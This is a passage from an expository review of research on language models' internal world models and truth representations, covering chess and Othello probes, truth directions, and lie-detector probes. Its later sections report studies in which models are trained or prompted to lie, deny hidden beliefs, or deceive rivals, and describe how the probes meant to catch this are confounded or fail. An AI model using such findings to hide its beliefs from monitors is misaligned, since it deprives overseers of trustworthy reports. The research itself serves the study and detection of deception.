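A network may fail to distinguish states because its training doesn't separate them. Vafa and colleagues found strong evidence of this when they tested two Othello networks built by Li and colleagues. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Experts make only a small fraction of the legal moves, so training a network to predict their play does little to make it distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. The data for the taxi network trained on shortest routes had a similar gap, since it contained no wasteful turns.

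The random-route taxi network distinguished different states almost perfectly, so too little variety doesn't explain its errors. It erred by treating one state as if it were two. Ecological veridicality allows this, since it forbids only merging states that the tasks separate. But when the network allowed a continuation after one route to a corner and not after another, it must have been wrong in one of the two cases.

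Imperfect optimization is a better explanation. A network that doesn't recognize that two routes end at the same corner must learn separately what can follow each one, and it will see some routes very rarely. Other ways of training on the same kind of taxi data reduce the problem. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Its compression score of 0.71 was the highest of the four methods compared. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also improved compression by having the network predict several turns at once. The taxi routes therefore contained enough information for a more coherent model than ordinary training produced.

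A network's model may also be accurate in familiar situations and fail elsewhere. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks, and those trained on the most data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test games. Each network then played an opponent that chose whichever legal move was most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Most of the networks made an illegal move in nearly every game. One network trained on 16 million human games did so in only about 39% of games, but this rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves, which produce positions that people rarely reach.

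Many of the chess networks also became unreliable after move 150, the limit in their training data. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so these networks had learned something narrower than the rules. The taxi network similarly failed to track its location on unusual journeys. The best overall description of the failures is therefore that the networks were accurate only in familiar situations. This is compatible with the other two explanations, because training corrects the errors a network makes often and leaves many of the rarer ones.

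Balogh and Jelasity also found that a network can make an illegal move even when its activations contain the right board. In one experiment, the opponent tried to make a probe misread the board. Only 19% of the illegal moves by the network trained on human games would have been legal on the board the probe decoded, so a mistaken board can't explain most of them. They conclude that the decoded boards have no causal effect on most of the networks' predictions. But they read the boards from the last layer, where a network may already have finished using them. The edits to Othello-GPT's earlier layers are stronger evidence about that network than these results are about chess networks in general.

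### Can more training repair the incoherence?

More data reliably helped the chess networks, but much less against an opponent that looked for weaknesses. When the data grew from 500,000 random games to 10 million, the success rate of an opponent making random moves fell from 95% to 67%. The success rate of the opponent looking for weaknesses fell only from 99.6% to 97.2%. Larger networks don't always fix the problem either, since two of the incoherent taxi networks had 1.5 billion weights.

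Random data improved the Othello and taxi networks, but it is not always better. The chess network trained on 10 million random games failed more often against the strongest opponent than the one trained on 16 million human games, even when the human-trained network started from unfamiliar positions. Random games reach many strange positions, but chess has so many that even 10 million games cover very few of them. Training the chess networks to report the board as a second task made almost no difference.

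Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the results of its actions, but doesn't necessarily teach it how those results come about. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* that reward gives little information about how actions change the environment. During reinforcement learning, they therefore also trained language models to predict the effects of their actions, and performance improved on all three of their benchmarks. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) instead rewarded models for correctly predicting the next state of the environment. This improved their performance on household and customer-service tasks, even though they received no reward for completing those tasks.

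Training a model directly on how its environment changes can also make its short-term predictions very accurate. In *From Word to World* (2025), language models trained this way predicted the next state correctly 99% of the time in a simulated household and 98% in a simulated science laboratory. These results are good evidence that models can learn much more about their environments than they learn from reward alone, but weaker evidence of a coherent world model, because the taxi networks also predicted single steps almost perfectly.

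## Do language models represent whether a statement is true?

A network can use facts about its world without representing any sentence as true or false. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas, it relied on an internal representation of Texas. This doesn't show that true statements such as "Dallas is in Texas" and "Seven is larger than four" produce a shared internal state that false ones such as "Dallas is in Canada" don't. Since 2022, researchers have searched language models for such a state, usually as a truth direction.

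### Probes trained on labeled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements. About half were true. Their probe, a small neural network, read a language model's activations at the last token of each statement. To check that the probe generalized across topics, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025).

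Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b. On most topics left out of training, their probes were right between 69% and 83% of the time. The probes did better on cities and capitals, but those two sets of statements overlapped. A probe that had learned only about animals and cities could hardly do this well on chemical elements, so the activations must contain something common to true statements on different topics.

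### Searching without labels

A labeled probe needs people who already know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that could also work where people can't check what a model writes. Their contrast-consistent search relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

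1. Answer each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No."
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version, so that the word itself no longer distinguishes the two groups.
3. Train a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, that make the sum of two losses as small as possible:

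$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A probe could minimize the consistency loss alone by outputting 0.5 for everything, or the confidence loss alone by outputting 0 for everything. Together, the two losses push it to give one answer a probability near 1 and the opposite answer a probability near 0. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this happens even if the model's credence is 0.6, so at best the probe shows which answer the model favors, not how strongly.

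The losses also don't determine which end of the direction means "true." Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever choice gave higher accuracy, so the lowest possible score was 50%.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for their bias toward particular answers, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. On GPT-J, the only model tested that has the left-to-right design of today's chatbots, contrast-consistent search was right just 61.7% of the time. But the directions it found carried over between tasks. One learned from Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the other sets of questions.

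In one experiment by Burns and colleagues, a model's activations still contained correct answers that were missing from its output. When the researchers put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered its accuracy, rather than the errors.

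### A direction that changes the model's answers

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. They also negated some statements and joined others with "and" or "or."

To find where Llama 2 might store a judgment about a statement, researchers gave it a prompt ending with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE." They then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement, in certain layers, moved the model toward "TRUE," so they looked for a truth direction there.

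Their probe is the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. It classified statements about as well as ordinary trained probes in the larger models, but it was much better for editing the models' activations.

For example, suppose a model records truth as $t = 1$ or $t = -1$ in one number, and an unrelated feature adds $f$ to both that number and a second one. The activations are then $(t + f,\ f)$. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves $t$. But to make a false statement look true, we must add 2 to the first number and leave the second alone. An edit along the probe's direction would also lower the second number, disturbing the unrelated feature. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements points along the first number only, because $f$ averages out.

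Marks and Tegmark took a direction from statements about cities and their negations, then used it to edit the model's activations for statements about Spanish words. An edit scored 0 if it had no effect and 1 if it made the model call false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones, or the reverse. In the model with 13 billion weights, their direction scored 0.85 for making false statements look true and 0.97 for making true ones look false. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear probe, scored 0.33 and 0.52.

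This meets Harding's requirement that the system use the information, at least when a prompt asks for a verdict. It is less certain what the direction represents. A direction taken from likely and unlikely text without factual claims scored 0.70 and 0.54, so part of the effect may come from how probable a sentence is.

The wording of the statements explains very little of the probes' accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on only the words of the statements about cities and their negations. The classifier scored 0.50, which is chance, on negated statements about Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same test in the models with 13 and 70 billion weights.

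### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested their probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Probes trained on affirmative statements were right about only 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts, which is worse than guessing. They then retrained the probes with the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

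Contrast-consistent search did no better. On simple sentences paired with their negations, it was right 50% to 57% of the time, although its loss was close to zero. In the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, because it had learned to detect "not." Detecting "not" satisfies both losses, since every pair gets one high probability and one low one, but it identifies the true sentence only about half the time.

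Subtracting each group's average was meant to prevent this. It stops a linear probe from completely separating the two groups, because it makes the probe's average score, before conversion to a probability, the same for both. But the probes behind these figures had an extra layer, which let them use other differences between the groups.

In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed that truth occupies two directions instead of one. As Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, explain, a general truth direction $t_G$ separates true from false statements of both kinds, while a polarity direction $t_P$ separates them in opposite ways depending on whether they are negated. In symbols, the activations for a statement are roughly

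$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

For affirmative statements, the two directions always go together, so a probe trained only on those learns their sum, $t_G + t_P$. A true negated statement lies at $t_G - t_P$ from the average, and the probe gives it the score

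$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

The probe is therefore right if $t_G$ is longer, at chance if the two are equally long, and systematically wrong if $t_P$ is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements makes $t_P$ cancel out. In Levinstein and Herrmann's second attempt, negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data, so training would have done little to stop their probes from relying on the sum.

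Marks and Tegmark suggest that the polarity direction might represent how closely the things named in a statement are associated. The close association between Paris and France goes with truth in "Paris is in France" but with falsehood in "Paris is not in France."

The repair, Bürger's general direction, works well on at least one newer model. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted it to Qwen3-32B and measured an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements. AUROC is 1 if a probe ranks every true statement above every false one, 0.5 if it does no better than chance, and 0 if it ranks every false statement above every true one.

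Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions shifts across a model's layers. In layer 7 of a 32-layer Llama 3.1 model, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for 10%. At layer 12, which they say Bürger's team had analyzed, each accounted for about 33%. After that, the general direction accounted for more. As expected from the formula, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but did well from the middle layers on. The two-direction picture may therefore describe a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how it represents truth.

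The choice of layer doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, though, because they used some of the last layers of their model.

### More capable models, harder statements

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the probes' failures were due more to the models than to the probes. They trained simple probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. In Llama 2, the probes failed on all six topics in the model with 7 billion weights and succeeded on four in the model with 13 billion. In Llama 3.1, they succeeded on four topics in the model with 8 billion weights, five in the model with 70 billion, and all six in a version of the 70-billion model trained to follow instructions.

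Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard. Their comparison suggests that size isn't the only cause of the difference, since the 8-billion-parameter model is barely larger than the 7-billion one that failed on everything, but it is newer and had better training. The probes can't have created the direction by themselves, because on a copy of the 8-billion model with random weights they scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

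Within the Llama 2 family, size seemed to affect how models represented truth. Marks and Tegmark found that the smallest model grouped comparisons of numbers by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty." In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, and a probe trained on "larger than" statements was right about only 7% of the "smaller than" ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in the same direction, but the same test gave only 55%, so a probe still needed both kinds of statement to find a direction that worked for both.

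*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that in small language models, a single direction captures less of what a full probe can detect when the model has learned fewer of the facts.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or." The probes did better than chance on every topic, but on several they did noticeably worse with "or." Bao and colleagues also report that the probes transfer to answers to exam and trivia questions. Poulis and colleagues describe that transfer as weaker and investigate whether question difficulty was responsible.

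Researchers tested probes on statements that took progressively more steps to check. A probe trained on simple statements about cities handled negation and "and" well in the later layers. It did much worse on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany," followed by a list of five. Training on a similar task with two cities didn't help. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of that length. In arithmetic, a probe trained on expressions with two operations scored below 0.65 on those with three.

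Some of this failure may have occurred because the models couldn't answer the questions, rather than because of how they represent truth. Poulis and colleagues tested models with at most 9 billion weights and didn't check whether those models could answer the questions. If a model hasn't calculated $(37+15)/(12-8)$, a probe can't read from it whether a proposed answer is correct.

Whether the model is asked to judge a statement also matters. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts without such a question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one. Burns and colleagues had warned that their method requires a model to be actively evaluating truth, and these results suggest that a model may not always do so when it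 reads a statement on its own.

### Why true statements might keep company

There is no obvious reason why training on text should produce a general truth direction. To predict how Ana will finish a sentence about her train, a model needs information about trains and about Ana's beliefs, but it doesn't need to represent what a true claim about trains has in common with a true claim about Spanish.

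Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that representing truth helps a model predict text because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

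They built the smallest setting in which this could happen. Each training example has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as France's capital and Paris, then Churchill's nationality and British. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that ignores the first pair has to give the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$ every time. A model that checks the first pair can be certain after a true one and spread its bets after a false one. If there are many possible attributes, this lowers the loss on the second attribute by

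$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is a full bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A one-layer transformer can check whether the attribute it reads matches the one it has stored for the subject. It subtracts one from the other, so they cancel if the pair is true, but both remain and lengthen the activation vector if it is false. The network then divides the vector by its length, as transformers routinely do. Suppose the squared length is 2 after a true pair and 4 after a false one. A number that was 1 in both cases becomes 0.71 after the true pair and 0.5 after the false one, so a linear probe can tell them apart. The same division strengthens the model's preference for the correct second attribute after a true pair.

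Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the weights of such a network on data that was 99% true. It memorized the facts within 1,000 batches of examples, and at first it was almost certain of the correct second attribute even after a false pair. A truth direction appeared abruptly after around 7,500 batches, about when the network became less confident after false pairs. The direction still formed when 99.9% of the examples were true, but not when all of them were true.

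Real models partly fit this account. Llama 3 8B was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a factual sentence correctly when it followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. Shifting the activations toward the "true" side tended to raise the probability of the correct completion. Ravfogel and colleagues also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model, saved at different points in training. They tested how many facts the model could complete and whether a probe could distinguish true preceding statements from false ones.

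| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The truth signal grew as the model gained knowledge, rather than appearing suddenly afterward. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that division by length produced the signal in Pythia, and they present their mechanism as one of several ways such a signal could arise.

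Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weak. In a collection of news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that an attack did not take place would count as containing a false event.

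### Guessing what kind of author is writing

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn to recognize types of author. Authors who are usually right may share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Joshi and colleagues call such a group a truthful persona. A model that has learned this persona can predict that an author who fits it will be right about a new subject too.

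If a language model represents whether a statement is true, it should be possible to predict whether the model will answer truthfully before it writes anything. Joshi and colleagues tested this with Alpaca, an early chat model, on questions that people often answer with misconceptions. A probe given only the model's activations for the question predicted the truthfulness of the answer with a weighted F1 score of about 65% (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). This was better than guessing, but the probe may have been detecting trick questions.

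Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Training Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and training it on false answers lowered the share to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia produced no improvement. However, "no" is often the right answer to questions of this kind, and the model could have learned that pattern without any notion of truth. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, a difference well within the margin of error.

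The clearest support comes from an experiment in which Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on equations written by simulated authors. Each operation had a true meaning and a false one, so an author might give either 5 or 1 as the result of combining 3 and 2. In one version of the experiment, some authors were reliable about every operation, while in the other, each author was reliable about some operations and unreliable about the rest.

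When the training data included consistently reliable authors, a model that had seen a new author use three operations correctly predicted that the author would also use a fourth correctly. Without them, it predicted that even the most reliable new author would get the fourth wrong, because the most similar author in the training data used that operation incorrectly. Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever kind of author it was imitating. The model apparently computed both answers and then selected one.

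The two explanations are compatible, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe theirs as a simple mathematical version of the persona idea. Under the persona explanation, however, a model can also use an author's style, which can reveal a persona before the author makes any factual claim. In Ravfogel's toy world, style carries no information, so the model can recognize a falsehood only by comparing it with a stored fact. Pythia's truth signal grew alongside its knowledge, which fits Ravfogel's explanation somewhat better. Llama became less confident after false sentences, which fits both explanations because false sentences are also a sign of an unreliable author.

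Both explanations allow the direction to depart from the truth where most authors are wrong. In Ravfogel's toy world, the correct attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject in the training data. If a misconception is more common in real text than the fact it contradicts, the same mechanism would mark the misconception as true.

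## Do truth probes read truth or something that goes with it?

A truth probe learns to predict the labels on its training statements, so it can learn any property that fits those labels. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a well-known failure of image classifiers. If every cow in the training photos stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to recognize the background and call a cow on a beach a camel.

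They think truth probes are especially prone to this, because researchers can use only statements that people can label with confidence. A statement about which country a city is in qualifies, but "We are morally responsible for our choices" doesn't. Nearly all the true statements that remain are also commonly believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say in public. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would score as well as one that detects "true." Their results would differ on statements whose truth people don't know, which is where a truth probe would be most useful.

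Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but its test, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, has a similar weakness. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$, such as being commonly believed,

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x\text{, or not } P) = 1.$$

So "true and commonly believed" passes this test, as "true" does. Levinstein and Herrmann add that the other laws of probability would rule out some rival properties, but many would remain.

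### What a search without labels can find

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved something stronger. Take any feature that divides questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and let $h$ be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ has the losses

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h - (1-(1-h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(h,\,1-h)^2 = 0.$$

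This probe has the lowest possible loss, yet it contains no information about the answers. Probes with a higher loss can also give different answers without a change in loss. If we replace each of the two probabilities, p, with 1 − p, we reverse the probe's answer to a question but keep the same loss (once we correct a small asymmetry in the confidence term). So for any probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that sorts them that way.

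These theorems don't show which probe will result from training, or that a linear probe could express every such feature, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search and two simpler unsupervised methods fell to chance on the reviews. The simpler methods usually identified the random word instead, and a substantial share of the contrast-consistent probes identified it perfectly. Probes trained on labeled reviews still worked, so the model hadn't lost the information.

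A more realistic prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The unsupervised probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's real sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the answer matched the one in her opinion, rather than a representation of what she believes.

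A third prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always getting companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't give her answer for the text being classified. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would, and did well on other topics. They differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The two simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic.

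Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have the same problem. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, and a model needs to track them to predict text, as with Ana's mistaken belief about her train. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, since a model of Internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

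### Characters who deny known facts

Labels rule out "Banana" and "Shed," but may not rule out subtler confounders. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for these in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) by prompting models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. For example, the models denied that the 1969 Moon landing was staged when answering as the assistant, but said it was staged when playing a conspiracy theorist.

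The researchers count eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception, but one comes in two versions, so there are nine sets of scores. They first tested each answer after the prompt that had produced it. A probe can pass this test by reading the prompt alone, because every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true one follows the assistant's. They then put both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests set truth against a possible confounder:

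- **Likelihood.** The model plays a game in which wrong answers earn points. After many rounds, the wrong answer is far more probable than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows her reply to agree or disagree with this belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The probe has to rank a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)" for 7 + 6, above a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]."

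The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. One probe, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?"

| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
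| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| "Did you lie?" as a follow-up | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
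| "Are you a helpful AI?" answered yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" answered yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The follow-up probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt. It scored 0.99 when they shared the assistant's prompt, so inserting answers the model hadn't given in that context doesn't explain the drop. Eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.4 when telling the truth broke an instruction. The ninth scored 0.96 but ranked answers backward in two of the other tests.

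To avoid these confounders, von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple statements, some of them negated, and on questions whose instructions conflict with the truth. For example, the model is instructed to answer "No" to everything and asked whether oxygen has the symbol O, but "Yes" is still labeled "true." These conflicting examples explain only part of the improvement with the characters. Reading the activations at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the end of the statement, alone raised the plain-statement probe from 0.61 to 0.90 with a shared prompt. The conflicting examples raised the chat version from 0.89 to 0.98 and accounted for all of the improvement on compliance.

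### Misled probes and a separable signal

The results suggest that the earlier probes were partly detecting something other than truth. They also suggest that the models' activations still separated true answers from false ones, even while the models played characters who denied the truth.

Compliance can't be the only confounder that affected the earlier probes. The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict a prompt had the lowest compliance score, 0.03, but scored 0.90 with a shared character prompt. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but only 0.17 with a shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that other confounders have yet to be found.

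The second reading is also not fully supported, because the researchers kept only questions that the models answered correctly as the default assistant. On those questions, the true answer is also what the model would normally say, so a probe for either could score 0.98. The new probe did worst with characters from fiction. On Gemma 3 with a shared prompt, its score fell to 0.69 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books, perhaps because the training text describes that world so fully that the model mixes facts about it with facts about ours.

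A simpler experiment shows how a probe's results can suggest that the truth has disappeared from a model's representations when it hasn't. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same, so training a truth probe and a "required answer" probe on ally prompts uses identical labels and produces the same probe. With a rival, the two values are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for truth is $a$, its AUROC for the required answer is $1-a$.

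Jayabahu used rewards to train a version of Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first score alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth. However, the second probe needed labeled examples of lies, which researchers may not have for a model that hasn't yet been caught lying.

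The second probe may also have been reading a copy of the value stated in the prompt. In another version of the game, a model told to deceive rivals had to work out the value by comparing two queue lengths. A probe could then read the value only from the deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But information in the activations needn't affect what the model says. When Jayabahu shifted the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the second probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

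### Models with verified hidden beliefs

Testing a lie detector requires a model that believes the opposite of what it says. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may have only learned to produce the words. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models trained for such tests and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

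They first prompted 31 openly available models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights to lie in response to trivia questions the models could answer correctly. They compared four detectors: a probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, their own follow-up probe, a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, and another language model that judges the written reasoning and answer. All four worked better on more capable models.

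Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One model assumes the user is female. It mentions this in its written reasoning and uses feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French, but if the user asks, it denies knowing. When collecting the models' answers, the researchers kept only those whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. On new tasks where the belief was relevant, the models with beliefs about the user's gender acted on them 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with the other.

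The next table compares the median results for prompted and trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-or-dishonest probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
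| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

An AUROC of 0.75 is still well above chance, so some of the lost accuracy must come from the threshold for calling an answer a lie. The researchers had set that threshold so that about 1% of ordinary answers would exceed it.

They also put the instructions for the gender models in a prompt instead of training the behavior. The follow-up probe then had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training probably caused its decline. The other two detectors did badly even with the prompt, apparently because they had learned to recognize other kinds of lies.

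The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues warn that their method favored the judge, because they had verified the models' beliefs by looking for them in the written reasoning, which the judge also reads. A lie would be harder to detect if the model's belief didn't appear in its reasoning. They also argue that any test of this kind is circular, because researchers must be able to detect a model's beliefs to show that it believes the opposite of what it says. They can therefore only test lies that are already detectable in some way. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help as one auditing tool among several.

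### A signal that changes with the context

A truth signal should sometimes change with context. For example, "The children are wet" should become more credible after "Four children are playing in some water." In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes respond correctly to such premises. On science questions, a probe for Llama 2 7B gave answers an average probability of 0.50 without premises. The average rose to 0.78 when the premises supported the answer and fell to 0.24 when they contradicted it.

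But irrelevant text changed the probe's output about as much as the real premise did. On average, an unrelated premise had 0.90 times the effect, and random characters had 1.04 times the effect. Training a probe on examples with premises reduced these figures to 0.58 and 0.52. Schouten and colleagues also edited Llama 2 13B's activations for a premise to make the premise look less true. The probabilities of the answers that the premise supported then fell by up to about ten percentage points, so the model seems to use this signal when it draws conclusions.

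A probe's signal can even reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with the answers already filled in, and trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included two examples of reversed answers, the probe ranked false answers above true ones. They then added opposite-day conversations to the probe's training data and found a direction that identified true answers correctly in both settings.

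That direction also failed. Replaying a conversation in which an AI system describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god made the probe rank false answers about these subjects above true ones, while basic science questions were largely unaffected. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 99% to 95% on general facts. A conversation about AI consciousness had a similar effect on the probe, although the correct label for "Do you experience qualia?" is debatable. The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 showed the same reversals, but the 4-billion-weight version showed little change.

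### The world, the speaker or the expected answer

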